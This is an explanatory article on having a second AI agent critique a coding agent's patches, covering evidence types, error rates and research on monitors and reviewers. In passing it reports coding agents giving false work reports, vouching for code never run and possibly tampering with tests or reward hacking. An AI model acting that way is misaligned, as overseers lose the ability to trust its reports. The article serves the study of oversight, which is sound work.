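# Critique of a coding agent's work by a second agent that sees the console output

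## What the protocol is and who does what

Critique by a second agent is a method of checking software that an AI system has written. One system, the solver, works on a programming task, submits its changes and explains why they are correct. A second system, the critic, reads what the solver did, including the commands it ran and their full output, runs its own checks and reports any mistakes. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then decides whether to accept the work. The method is meant to let people supervise programming they lack the time or skill to check line by line.

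Developers now give real tasks to products such as Claude Code and Cursor, which return a finished change and a confident summary. The user then has to decide whether to believe the summary. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at real programming problems, and 101 of the attempts failed the official tests.

### Agents, repositories, consoles and tests

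Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent keeps working toward a goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that takes a goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan until it finishes or hits a stopping condition. Under this definition, a human checks in far less often than the agent acts.

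A coding agent works in a repository, which holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. It types commands into a console, which prints the results. The log of these commands and outputs is the console record. Researchers usually run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep a bad command from doing damage outside. At the end, the agent submits an explanation of its work along with a patch, the set of lines to remove from the project and lines to add.

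Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that each call one piece of the software with a known input and compare the result with the right answer. For example, a test of an addition function might call it with 2 and 3 and fail unless it returns 5. The solver can usually see and run some of a project's tests, which make up the partial test suite. Researchers hold back the rest, called hidden tests, because a solver that can read a test can write code that satisfies only that test. The full test suite includes both the visible and the hidden tests.

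Much of the research takes its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real projects. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes the "Verified" version as 500 issues (reports of a bug or a wanted change) from open-source Python repositories on GitHub. Each task has two groups of official tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while "pass-to-pass" tests already pass and must keep passing. Guo and colleagues ran both groups on every patch, after removing any tests the solver had added.

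### The sequence of steps

1. The solver receives a repository and a description of the problem, typically the text of an issue.
2. It works in the sandbox: it reads files, edits them, and runs programs and whatever tests it can see.
3. It submits a patch and an explanation.
4. The critic receives the task, the patch, the explanation and the console record. It also gets its own copy of the patched repository, where it can run commands.
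5. The critic writes a critique. A good one names a specific fault and gives a command that anyone can repeat to see it. The critic may also report that it found nothing wrong.
6. In some versions the solver replies.
7. The judge reads the work and the critique and accepts or rejects the patch. Some designs also allow "uncertain".
8. Researchers run the full test suite and compare its result with the verdict. Neither the solver nor the critic nor the judge has seen that result.

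The last step is done only in experiments, because a company that uses a coding agent to build a new feature has no hidden tests for it. If it did, it would have little need for the critic. Researchers use tasks with known outcomes to learn how far they could trust a critic on tasks whose outcomes are unknown.

Researchers compare step 6 with consultancy, in which the judge hears the solver's defence but no independent critic. The difference between the two conditions measures what the critic adds.

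Guo and colleagues justify using a second agent, rather than having the solver review itself, by pointing to an old worry in software engineering that things made together can fail together. If the solver misunderstood the task, the test it writes for its own patch may contain the same misunderstanding and pass. A separate critic reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since two models can also make related errors.

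### A worked example: the Django patch

Django is a Python framework for building websites. Programmers use its "lookups" to fetch records from a database. The `isnull` lookup selects records by whether a field is empty. For example, asking for articles with `author__isnull=True` returns those without an author, and `author__isnull=False` returns the rest.

Some programmers passed in other values, such as the number 1. Ericson explained in *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, a ticket on Django's issue tracker, that this worked in simple queries but broke silently in certain queries that combine several tables. The maintainers agreed that Django should stop accepting anything except the Boolean values `True` and `False`. One of them, Mariusz Felisiak, sketched the check as `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`, where `self.rhs` is the value the programmer passed in. He also said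 he could imagine a lot of people using 1 and 0.

GPT-5.4's patch for this task, which Guo and colleagues use to illustrate their benchmark, uses a different check, rejecting the value if `self.rhs not in (True, False)`. Read as English, this condition matches the requirement almost word for word. The patch puts the check in the right place and includes a new test for the requested behaviour. An accompanying explanation might read (the wording is invented): "The lookup now rejects any value other than True or False. I added the check where Django builds the query, and a regression test to cover it."

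The flaw comes from how Python defines Booleans. *PEP 285* (van Rossum, 2002) defines the Boolean type as a kind of integer, so `True == 1` and `False == 0` both hold. The word `in` looks for an equal value, so Python finds 1 in `(True, False)` and the check still lets the integer 1 through. The check does reject text such as `'true'`, so a test that used text would pass without showing whether the check rejects 1.

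What follows is an illustration of the critic's turn; Guo and colleagues report no such exchange. The critic reads the check, suspects it, and runs one command:

`python -c "print(1 not in (True, False))"`

The console prints `False`. The critic then needs only a couple of sentences to explain that the check does not catch the integer 1, a non-Boolean value that Django should reject according to the issue, and that testing the value's type with `isinstance` would fix it. A judge who has never used Django can repeat the command in a second. A careful critic would also run a real query with `isnull=1` in the patched repository, in case other code rejects the value.

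The official suite's test `test_isnull_non_boolean_value` still fails on the patch, so the correct verdict is "reject". Given the full record of the solver's run but not this test result, the reviewing model in the study returned "uncertain" by majority vote. It consistently rejected the patch when it was also given the result.

In Debian's *tests.py*, a copy of the test file from Django 3.2, the test of that name contains four queries, all with `isnull=1`, the value that the solver's check lets through. The test passes only if Django issues a particular deprecation warning, which tells users that the practice will soon stop working. According to the ticket's description, Django should raise an error instead, but the maintainers settled on a warning later in the discussion. In these experiments, "correct" always means "passes the full test suite". If the benchmark's version of the test is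 the same as Debian's, a patch that recognised 1 and raised an error would therefore count as incorrect even though it did what the description specified, and a critic who approved it would be recorded as mistaken. GPT-5.4's patch should be rejected on either reading, because 1 triggers neither an error nor a warning.

### Two error rates

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Researchers need to measure each one separately, both for the critic's own verdict and for the verdict the judge gives after reading the critique.

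The catch rate is the share of flawed solutions that the reviewer rejects, P(reject | flawed), and the over-rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects, P(reject | correct). Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject every correct solution. On the 154 GPT-5.4 attempts, that reviewer would still be right 66% of the time, because 101 of them were flawed.

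The share of a reviewer's rejections that are justified depends on how often the solver fails. Suppose a reviewer has a catch rate of 0.8 and an over-rejection rate of 0.2. On the 101 flawed and 53 correct attempts, it would reject about 81 of the flawed ones and 11 of the correct ones, so 88% of its rejections would be justified. If the same reviewer checked a better solver, with only 10 flawed patches in every 100, it would reject 8 flawed patches and 18 correct ones, and fewer than a third of its rejections would be justified. As solvers improve, over-rejection therefore becomes a more serious problem than missed flaws.

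Two counting rules affect how to read published figures. Guo and colleagues keep "uncertain" verdicts in the denominators, so abstaining on a flawed patch lowers a reviewer's catch rate, while abstaining on a correct patch does not raise its over-rejection rate. For that reason they also report coverage, the share of cases the reviewer decides. A rejection also counts as a catch whatever the reason for it, so a critic that rejected the Django patch over its indentation would score the same as one that found the problem with 1.

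### Where the idea comes from

The protocol descends from proposals for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check without help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and attack each other's claims before a human judge picks the winner. That year Jan Leike and colleagues also proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants to help them evaluate work, use that help to train more capable systems, and repeat the process.

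Critique by a second agent depends on the idea that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. Model-written critiques made this idea testable. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques that help human evaluators, and in 2024 OpenAI's CriticGPT applied the method to code. Guo and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that critic models catch more bugs but often nitpick, which amounts to over-rejection. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by asking whether judging a critique is easier than writing one.

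An agent's work can be hard to check. A judge can read a single answer from beginning to end, but an agent leaves a long record of its actions. Syed and colleagues note that an early error can compound over many steps before a person sees it, and that some actions are difficult to reverse. The final patch may not show that a command deleted a file or changed a setting elsewhere on the machine.

Omissions are even harder to spot when reading a patch, because the patch shows only what the solver wrote and doesn't mark what is missing. Of the 101 flawed GPT-5.4 attempts, 76 lacked something the task required (such as a branch of the logic or a check), 9 broke something that used to work, and 16 changed no code.

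*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers who use software agents watched the agent's work only perfunctorily. One participant described eyeballing the steps and relying on the agent's own account to check that it had done the right thing. According to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents on long tasks now write more code than any developer can review, which leaves the automated test suite as the only real check. But *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests can establish whether a patch passes, not whether the solver produced it honestly. The solver might have looked up the original fix or tampered with the tests, and a critic could see that in the console record.

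### How close published experiments come

A limited search, up to early October 2026, found no published experiment that runs the whole sequence. Several run large parts of it.

The paper closest to this protocol is *Adversarial Review*, in which Claude Code works on SWE-bench Verified with full use of its tools and has two subordinate agents to review its work. But the main agent decides when to call the reviewers and when to edit, so the design tests a solver that consults critics rather than an independent critic whose findings go to a judge.

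In other systems, the critic is separate from the coding agent but cannot investigate for itself. The critic in *Opera* (2026) reads the messages between the coding agent and its underlying model and can insert advice, but it never runs a command or opens a file. The reviewing model in Guo and colleagues' study also only reads, while other parts of the system run the checks and pass on the results.

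In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the critic enters a copy of the agent's environment. It is told to drop the original task, use tools to check the environment's state, and end with a one-line verdict of correct or incorrect. But the tasks appear to involve operating apps, and the critique goes back to the agent to correct its next step. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a second, adversarial judge tries to overturn the first judge's ruling on whether an agent earned its pass. That study starts from runs that had already received full credit, so it cannot show how the judges would treat work that failed the tests.

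Running time may partly explain the gap. *Adversarial Review* compared only three methods on SWE-bench Verified, because a full run would take an estimated 300 hours or more per method.

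## What the critic is given to read

In the full protocol, the critic gets the task, the patch, the solver's explanation and the console record. A designer could provide less, such as the patch alone, replace the long record with an organised summary, or add the results of checks that the solver had no part in. This choice can matter more than the choice of critic. In the study by Guo and colleagues, one small model accepted all nine incomplete patches in a test group when it saw only the code changes. When it also saw official test results, it caught 98% of a larger set of flawed patches.

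### Testimony, structured evidence and grounded evidence

Guo and colleagues divide evidence into three kinds, according to who produced it and whether anyone checked it. Testimony is the solver's own text, including its final summary, running commentary and the output of tests it ran. Structured evidence is material that a review program has selected and arranged but not checked, such as changed lines grouped by requirement, automatic warnings, or a language model's list of what might be missing. Grounded evidence comes from a check that the review side ran itself, such as a test or a static analysis, which looks for errors in code without running it.

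Test output counts as the solver's testimony even though the console printed it, because the solver chose which tests to run and may have written them. A line reading "5 passed" is good evidence that five tests passed, but little evidence that they were the right tests. The console record is therefore a much better source than the solver's explanation for what the solver did, but not much better for whether the patch is correct.

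A "full record" usually combines the agent's actions with the reasoning it wrote while working. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates monitoring of the two, and counts commands, edits, test results and the final product as actions. A critic can be given the actions without the reasoning.

Even if the critic is given only the patch and not the coding agent's explanation, it may still read claims about the code in the comments. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) examines six features that might bias a model judging code, including comments that imply an expert wrote the code and comments that declare it correct.

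According to Guo and colleagues, a reviewer needs "groundability", meaning access to an independent check that can settle the disputed question. For example, a reviewer can run one query to settle whether Django's `isnull` lookup rejects the number 1, so that question is groundable. The question of whether a patch makes the project easier to maintain is much less groundable.

### The records and the reviewers

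Guo and colleagues kept each reviewer the same and changed what it read. Their 411 records come from three solvers. The main set is the 154 GPT-5.4 attempts described earlier. They added 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 44 of them flawed, to test whether the results carry over to another solver. The remaining 198 come from GPT-5.4 working in nine languages other than Python and from Claude Sonnet 5 working in Python. These are 61 correct patches and 137 submissions with no code changes, so they can show whether a reviewer accepts good work and notices missing work, but not whether it finds a bug.

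The 101 controlled cases supplement these. Thirty-seven are official reference patches, which are correct. Another 34 are reference patches from which the researchers deleted one necessary piece, so they knew exactly what was missing. The last 30 are a pilot set labeled using static checks, logs or case-by-case adjudication.

Six models served as reviewers, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to Qwen3 with 235 billion, plus GPT-4.1, whose parameter count OpenAI has not published. All were smaller or older than the main solver. Each reviewer voted five times on each case and the majority decided, with ties counting as "uncertain". These read-only reviewers also gave the final verdict, so the main experiments measure how well a critic judges, not whether its critique would help someone else judge.

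The solvers had only twelve turns per task, which helps explain the many empty submissions and probably makes flawed work more common here than in ordinary use of the same models.

### The patch alone and the full record

The nine incomplete patches came from a group of 32 Django tasks that the researchers used to design their method. Given only the patch, Llama accepted all nine, and GPT-4.1 had a catch rate of 0.27. Both rejected almost no correct patches, but so would any reviewer that accepts nearly every patch.

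Of the 137 empty submissions, Llama accepted 64 when it was given only the issue and the empty patch, and GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" on 126. A program that checks whether the patch has any lines would have judged all 137 correctly.

The full record did not give any of the six reviewers their best combination of catch rate and over-rejection rate. Given that record, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder caught only 17% of omissions. The record contains many more facts about what the solver did, but the reviewer still has to work out what the solver should have done and didn't.

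In *R2E-Gym* (2025), however, a model trained to predict whether a coding attempt succeeded was more accurate when it saw the full record as well as the patch. It classified 71.8% of attempts correctly, compared with 68.0% from the patch alone. When it picked the most promising of 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, its pick was correct on 37.6% of problems when it saw only patches and on 42.8% when it also saw the records.

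These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues. The *R2E-Gym* model was trained on labelled records, while Guo and colleagues gave their reviewers only instructions. Picking the best of 26 attempts is also easier than accepting or rejecting a single one, since the model only has to rank a good attempt above the bad ones. The gain is also modest, given that a perfect picker would have reached 64.4%.

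### An organised summary

Under ideal conditions, a summary helps the critic notice an important fact that a full record may bury. Guo and colleagues tested 15 of their damaged patches in which the code still ran but lacked a branch of its logic. With an ordinary structured summary, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of them and Llama caught 7%. When the summary also had a section naming the missing piece, both models caught all 15. Leaving that section empty did not produce the gain, so the improvement came from the section's content rather than the summary's layout.

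But the researchers knew what was missing because they had deleted it. On real patches the review program has to guess, and it flags correct work too. It warned that one correct PHP patch modified test files, which is true of any patch that adds a test. It also marked the main requirement "questionable" because it could not prove the patch met it. On the Django tasks, GPT-4.1 with summaries like this caught 91% of the flawed patches but also rejected 86% of the correct ones.

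The same thing happened on the 122 GPT-5.4 records that the researchers had held back from the design work:

| Reviewer | Summary: catch rate | Summary: over-rejection | Official results: catch rate | Official results: over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
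| GPT-OSS (120B) | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The rates in the two summary columns are close in every row. A reviewer with equal rates rejects flawed patches no more often than correct ones, so its verdict carries no information about whether a patch is correct. Llama did slightly worse, rejecting correct patches a little more often than flawed ones. The reviewers differ mostly in how often they reject patches overall, and bigger models were not reliably better.

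Llama's success on the Django lookup patch gives a misleading picture of how much summaries help. Llama voted five to nothing to accept the patch when it saw only the patch, and five to nothing to reject it when it also saw the summary, which mentioned that comparing against True and False can behave surprisingly for 0 and 1. Rejecting it was correct, but with such summaries Llama also rejected three quarters of the correct patches in the full set of 154.

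Summaries also leave things out. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured the effect on records of agents using tools, though not on software patches. They took cases that a model had judged correctly from the original record and showed it the same run with some detail hidden. When a single high-level action replaced several small steps, 31.0% of the correct verdicts became wrong or became abstentions. The loss was 30.9% when a helper agent's steps were hidden and 20.3% when the early history was cut. Restoring the details recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

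Sheshanarayana and Goli's failure rate counts only verdicts that were right with the full record and wrong with the shorter one, so it misses any wrong verdicts that a shorter record might correct. Still, the high recovery rate suggests that the missing details, not random variation between runs, caused most of the failures. A critic that works from a summary should at least be able to open the original record.

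*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes such an omission in a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. One of the platform's reports calculated the pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so the rate looked fine even though some checks had never run.

### Official test results as an upper bound

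The two right-hand columns of the table come from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues gave reviewers the outcome of the official test suite. Five of the six reviewers then improved on both rates, and GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 classified all 122 records correctly. On the Gemini records, the three reviewers tested caught all 44 flawed patches, and the only mistake was that Llama rejected one of the 15 correct patches.

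The reviewers with these near-perfect scores had been given the answer, because the official test result also defines whether a patch is correct or flawed. Guo and colleagues therefore call the experiment an upper bound. It shows that a weak reviewer can use a decisive check when it has one, which was not guaranteed.

Llama saw the correct PHP patch and two lines reporting that both groups of official tests had passed, but it voted five times to reject the patch. In four of the votes, it quoted a line that said "passed" and concluded that tests had failed. In the fifth, it changed the word to "failed" in the quotation. The issue text described at length how the software misbehaved before the patch, and Llama seems to have mistaken this for a description of the test results.

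Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters often made this kind of error. Of the 198 wrong rejections the researchers examined, 173 contradicted the evidence they cited. The model often treated failed commands from the solver's own session as decisive, although it had been instructed to go by the official results. Those commands had failed because of the environment, not the patch, so seeing the session output made the model's judgments worse in these cases.

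Guo and colleagues conclude that when a check gives a clear answer, a simple program should act on it rather than a language model, which could misread it. They also increased the number of votes taken from each reviewer from five to eleven, which changed the share of correct decisions by one to three percentage points on average.

### Tests that must fail first

Outside experiments, the reviewing system has to produce its own check. Guo and colleagues had a language model write a test for each patch and kept it only if it failed on the unpatched code, which makes it a fail-first test. A test that passes on the unpatched code can't be testing the behaviour the patch was meant to add. The failure also has to come from the missing behaviour, not from a broken import or a badly configured machine.

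One of their examples concerns the permissions Django gives uploaded files. Under the old code, some files got permission code 0600, and the patch set the default to 0644. The generated test uploaded a file and checked for 0644. It failed on the old code, where the file had 0600, and passed on the patched code. The patch was indeed correct.

Such a filter can have many bad tests to deal with. In *R2E-Gym*, many of the tests that the models wrote either did not reproduce the bug or failed even on the correct solution, mostly because the tests had errors. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patch from the best-ranked incorrect one. In a few cases, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

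The fail-first rule removes tests that never reproduced the bug, but it cannot remove tests that are too strict. If a test checks for something the issue never mentioned, it will fail on the old code, so the rule will keep it, and it will then fail on a correct patch. Guo and colleagues found one such test that the official reference solution failed. They also found a test that was too weak. It failed on the old code and passed on the patch, but it covered only part of what the task required, and the patch failed the official suite.

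The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study arrived at a similar rule on her own. A passing result was not enough for her to trust a test. She also wanted to see it fail on known faults, so she had those faults recreated.

Guo and colleagues built their tests into a cascade, a series of steps that stops as soon as one of them gives a verdict:

1. If the patch is empty, reject it.
2. If static analysis finds an error that the patch itself introduced, reject it.
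3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the issue and the patch and writes a test, with up to three attempts. If the test fails on the old code for the right reason, run it on the patched code. Accept the patch if the test passes and reject it if the test fails.
4. If there is still no verdict, Llama reads the issue, the record, the patch and the generated test, and votes five times.

Step 2 requires the patch to have introduced the error, because some projects already contain errors. Without this condition, the static analysis would have rejected two correct patches in the design set.

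After fixing these rules, the researchers ran the cascade once on the held-back GPT-5.4 records, of which they could score 121. It gave a verdict on 89% of them. The catch rate was 0.76 and the over-rejection rate 0.66, compared with 0.80 and 0.67 on the Gemini records. Only 32 of the GPT-5.4 patches were correct, so the 95% confidence interval for the over-rejection rate is wide, from 0.49 to 0.81, though even the low end would mean rejecting about half of the correct patches.

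The first three steps decided 36 patches and left the other 85 to Llama in step 4. Llama made 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections. Stopping after step 3 would have avoided those 19 but left 70% of the patches without a verdict.

The generated tests were weaker evidence than they may seem. Patches that failed a generated test were flawed 82% of the time, which Guo and colleagues consider strong evidence, and patches that passed were correct only 30% of the time. However, about 70% of all non-empty patches in this set were flawed. If the patches that got a usable test were typical, a failed test raised the probability of a flaw from about 70% to 82%, and a passed test left it at about 70%. The 82% and 30% figures also come from small samples, because the first three steps decided only 36 patches in total.

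### The same rates with a better solver

Nearly three quarters of the patches in that experiment were flawed. If a solver instead submitted 100 patches and only 10 were flawed, a cascade with a catch rate of 0.76 would reject about 8 of the 10. With an over-rejection rate of 0.66, it would also reject about 59 of the 90 correct patches. Someone checking the 67 rejected patches would find flaws in about 11% of them, compared with 10% if they picked patches at random.

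This calculation assumes that both rates would stay the same with a different mix of patches. Nobody has tested that, and there are reasons to doubt it. About 15 of the 89 flawed submissions in the experiment were empty, and step 1 catches those automatically. Without them, the catch rate would be roughly 0.72. A better solver would presumably submit fewer empty patches, and its remaining flaws might be harder to find. But its correct patches might also look less suspicious to Llama, which would reduce over-rejection.

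### Whether the explanation helps or misleads

The solver's explanation can save the critic a lot of work by showing which file matters, how the solver understood the task and what it left undone. Guo and colleagues found that agents disclosed 19 of 24 planted omissions in their own reports, and that an organised summary of the evidence revealed more. Such reports can give the critic useful leads for very little reading, but they depend on the solver being honest.

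The critic may respond to the solver's confidence instead of the code. *R2E-Gym* analyzes which passages received the most attention from its trained model when it wrongly approved a patch for SymPy, a mathematics library. The top two were the solver's list of its accomplishments, which included "Ensured edge cases are handled", and its cheerful announcement that the fix worked. These attention measurements do not prove that the passages caused the error.

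Removing the solver's written thoughts from the record also lowered the model's overall accuracy from 71.8% to 68.8%, so the thoughts contain useful information as well as misleading information. A confident solver is probably right more often than a struggling one, and a model trained on many records can learn to use that. But relying on the solver's confidence fails when the solver is confident and wrong, and a critic is meant to catch those errors.

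*No One Monitor Fits All* compared five ways of monitoring agents for misbehavior, using five models as monitors and two types of task. Access to the agent's reasoning could mislead the judge on tasks that involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the way work is scored instead of doing the task. The best method on average was "blind debate", in which the judge reads only the arguments of two debaters, not the record of the agent's actions.

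Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31. AUC measures how reliably a monitor gives bad runs higher suspicion scores than good ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But GPT-5 did well by reading the record directly, and the small model GPT-4o-mini gained less than stronger models from any of the strategies. Shielding the judge from the agent's reasoning therefore seems to help some judges and not others, and it may matter less for models newer than GPT-5. For the protocol here, these results suggest that the critic should read the explanation and the judge should see only what the critic could establish. No experiment has tested that arrangement on software patches.

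People also have trouble with convincing work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks provided. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

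Laziness does not explain this, because in 65 of the 71 cases the participant did more than run the required checks. But in 23 of those, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 5 of them the participant looked at the evidence but did not see what it meant.

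In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should come to zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal it, and neither would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge.

Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary whether participants saw an explanation, so their results cannot separate its effect from that of plausible code and passing checks. The tasks were short, and the researchers planted the defects. These varied widely in difficulty, with participants fixing 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the defects in the hardest task. The finding about passing checks still agrees with the interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, where developers who found agent-written code hard to review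 relied on test results as a guarantee that it was correct.

### Explanations that make checkable claims

The best argument for keeping the coding agent's explanations is that the critic can turn a specific one into a test. If the agent writes "A charge of 50 followed by a refund of 50 leaves a balance of 0", the critic can check that with one command. It can't do this with a vague explanation such as "I handled the edge cases".

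A critic can check some claims using only the console record. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with what they had actually done. In one type of task, it found six reports that the records contradicted. In four of them, the builder vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run. A critic can discover this by comparing the submitted file with the versions in the record, even without understanding the code. The patch and the explanation alone would not reveal it.

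Other claims need a new check. Solvers often dismiss a failing test by saying it failed before they changed anything. *FeatureArc* (2026) sorts such claims into those supported by a test of the original code, those nobody verified, and those contradicted by the record. A critic with a copy of the repository can usually settle an unverified claim by running the same test on the old code.

A required format could make explanations easier to check. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts an agent's report of a problem as grounded only if it names the problem and cites evidence that appears in what the agent observed during that run, a rule that a program can apply. Research reviewed in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tying status reports to the commands run, the code changes and checks of the system's state. According to the same review,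 developers' complaints about agents' reports include claims of actions never performed, success never achieved and overstated coverage.

A rule like this catches false claims better than it catches omissions, and most of the flawed GPT-5.4 patches were omissions. If the solver overlooked a requirement, its explanation will contain no claim about it. One way around this is to make the solver list every requirement in the task next to the command that demonstrates it, so that a requirement without a command stands out. This would not help with a requirement the solver had misunderstood, for the same reason that the solver's own tests may not.

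Coding agents can also report the facts correctly and still fail to reach the right verdict, as Gao (2026) found in an experiment with thirteen tasks in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*. In another experiment, all 122 verdicts were right, but sixteen of the responses contained misreported facts and eleven others contained claims stronger than was justified. A judge would have needed to assess the verdicts and the statements separately to catch those 27 faulty responses without discarding their correct verdicts.

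## How the critic checks the work by running commands

The critic in the full protocol has its own console, so when it suspects a fault it can run the code to check. Most of the reviewers in the previous section could only read the material they were given.

### From a requirement to a finding

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, separate judges that gather evidence from judges that don't. In their notation, an ordinary model judge computes ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under review, C is the supplied context (instructions or a reference answer, for example) and ŷ is the verdict. If the decisive fact is in neither x nor C, the judge has to guess. An "Agent-as-a-Judge" carries out a series of checks, numbered by t, before it decides:

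- aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ): from what it knows so far, sₜ, it picks its next action, aₜ, following some policy π.
- oₜ = Ω(aₜ): the action returns an observation, oₜ, such as a command's output.
- sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ): it updates what it knows.
- ŷ = g(s_T): after T checks, it turns what it knows into a verdict.

In the protocol described here, the critic does this work, and s₀ contains the task, the patch, the explanation and the console record. The definition in You et al. requires at least one action to obtain evidence, verify something specific or reconsider a judgment in light of another check. Repeating an overall judgment doesn't qualify, so the definition excludes the reviewers in Guo et al. that voted five times on the same text.

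The definition leaves open which actions are worth taking. For a software patch, a sensible loop looks like this, with the Django lookup as the example:

1. List what the task requires: the lookup should accept `True`, accept `False` and refuse everything else.
2. Guess how the patch might break one of these requirements. The patch compares values by equality, so the number 1 may get through.
3. Choose a command whose output depends on whether the guess is right.
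4. Run it in a copy of the solver's environment.
5. Read the output, then revise the guess or go on to the next requirement.
6. Write the finding: the requirement, what the code does instead, and the command that reproduces it.

The first step matters most for catching omissions, the most common flaw in the GPT-5.4 attempts, because a critic that starts from the changed lines may never think of what is missing. The third step is easy to get wrong. For instance, a query with the text `'true'` would not test this guess.

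Access to a repository doesn't guarantee that a critic will use it well. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to predict whether a patch would get the same test results as the official fix. The model could search the repository and run small Python scripts, but it could not run the project's code. On 200 patches, it was right 87.5% of the time when it made a single call with the changed files in front of it, and 87.0% of the time when it could explore for about 20 steps. Accuracy reached 93.0% only when the researchers also made it fill in a template that asked what each patch changed, how each test would run through the code and what followed. (The model also had the official fix and the new tests to read, which a critic in the protocol would not.)

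In one pair from a harder set, both patches tried to print the last two digits of a year, and one called `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. Without the template, the model reasoned that both would print "76" for the year 476. With the template, it looked up the definition of `format` and found that this Django file has its own function of that name, which expects a date, not a number, so the patch crashes. A critic allowed to run the patched code would have seen the crash on its first try, without suspecting anything about `format`.

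The critic also has to identify the right cause. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and 23 flaws were missed by all eight. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported something in a file that contained the flaw but blamed a different mechanism. A developer who acted on such a report might fix the wrong thing. If the report includes a command, the developer can at least run it to see whether the claimed failure happens.

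### Read-only, writable and live copies

The narrowest useful access is read-only. The reviewer in *Peer Pressure* (2026) may run up to 40 commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, but may not write files, run tests or start the application, so it can't damage anything. But according to *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), whose researchers validated a set of automatic checks, someone reading the code can spot a check that enforces the wrong rule and still miss a bug in one that enforces the right rule. The researchers therefore ran every check. The Django patch has the same kind of bug, since it tries to enforce the right rule but does so incorrectly.

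Write access lets the critic add its own tests, including the fail-first tests described earlier. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models write access. Each review ran in a fresh container, a disposable copy of the system, with the patch applied and no internet access, so the reviewer could not look up the official fix. The reviewer could read and write files and run any shell command, but it did not see the solver's messages.

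A critic with write access can alter the code it is judging, which is a good reason to give it a disposable copy. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) forbids its reviewer to change the repository. It also requires proof that the reviewer received the complete material and produced a usable response. Without that proof, a system could mistake a crashed review for one that found no faults.

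The copy can be fresh, or it can be the machine as the solver left it. A fresh copy tests the submitted patch alone, so code that works only because the solver installed a package or left a file behind during its session will fail there. The solver's own environment preserves side effects such as a deleted file or a changed setting. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives an example from office work. An agent emailed a slide deck to the group the user had named, and the record of its actions looked routine. But the group included an address outside the company, which a verifier discovered by querying the state of the system afterwards.

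Checks on a live machine can interfere with each other. *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification* (2026) deals with agents that operate graphical interfaces. It uses "probes" to investigate the environment the solver left, and each probe starts from wherever the last one stopped. A careless early check could therefore destroy evidence that a later one needs. A coding critic could avoid this by restoring a saved snapshot of the machine before each check.

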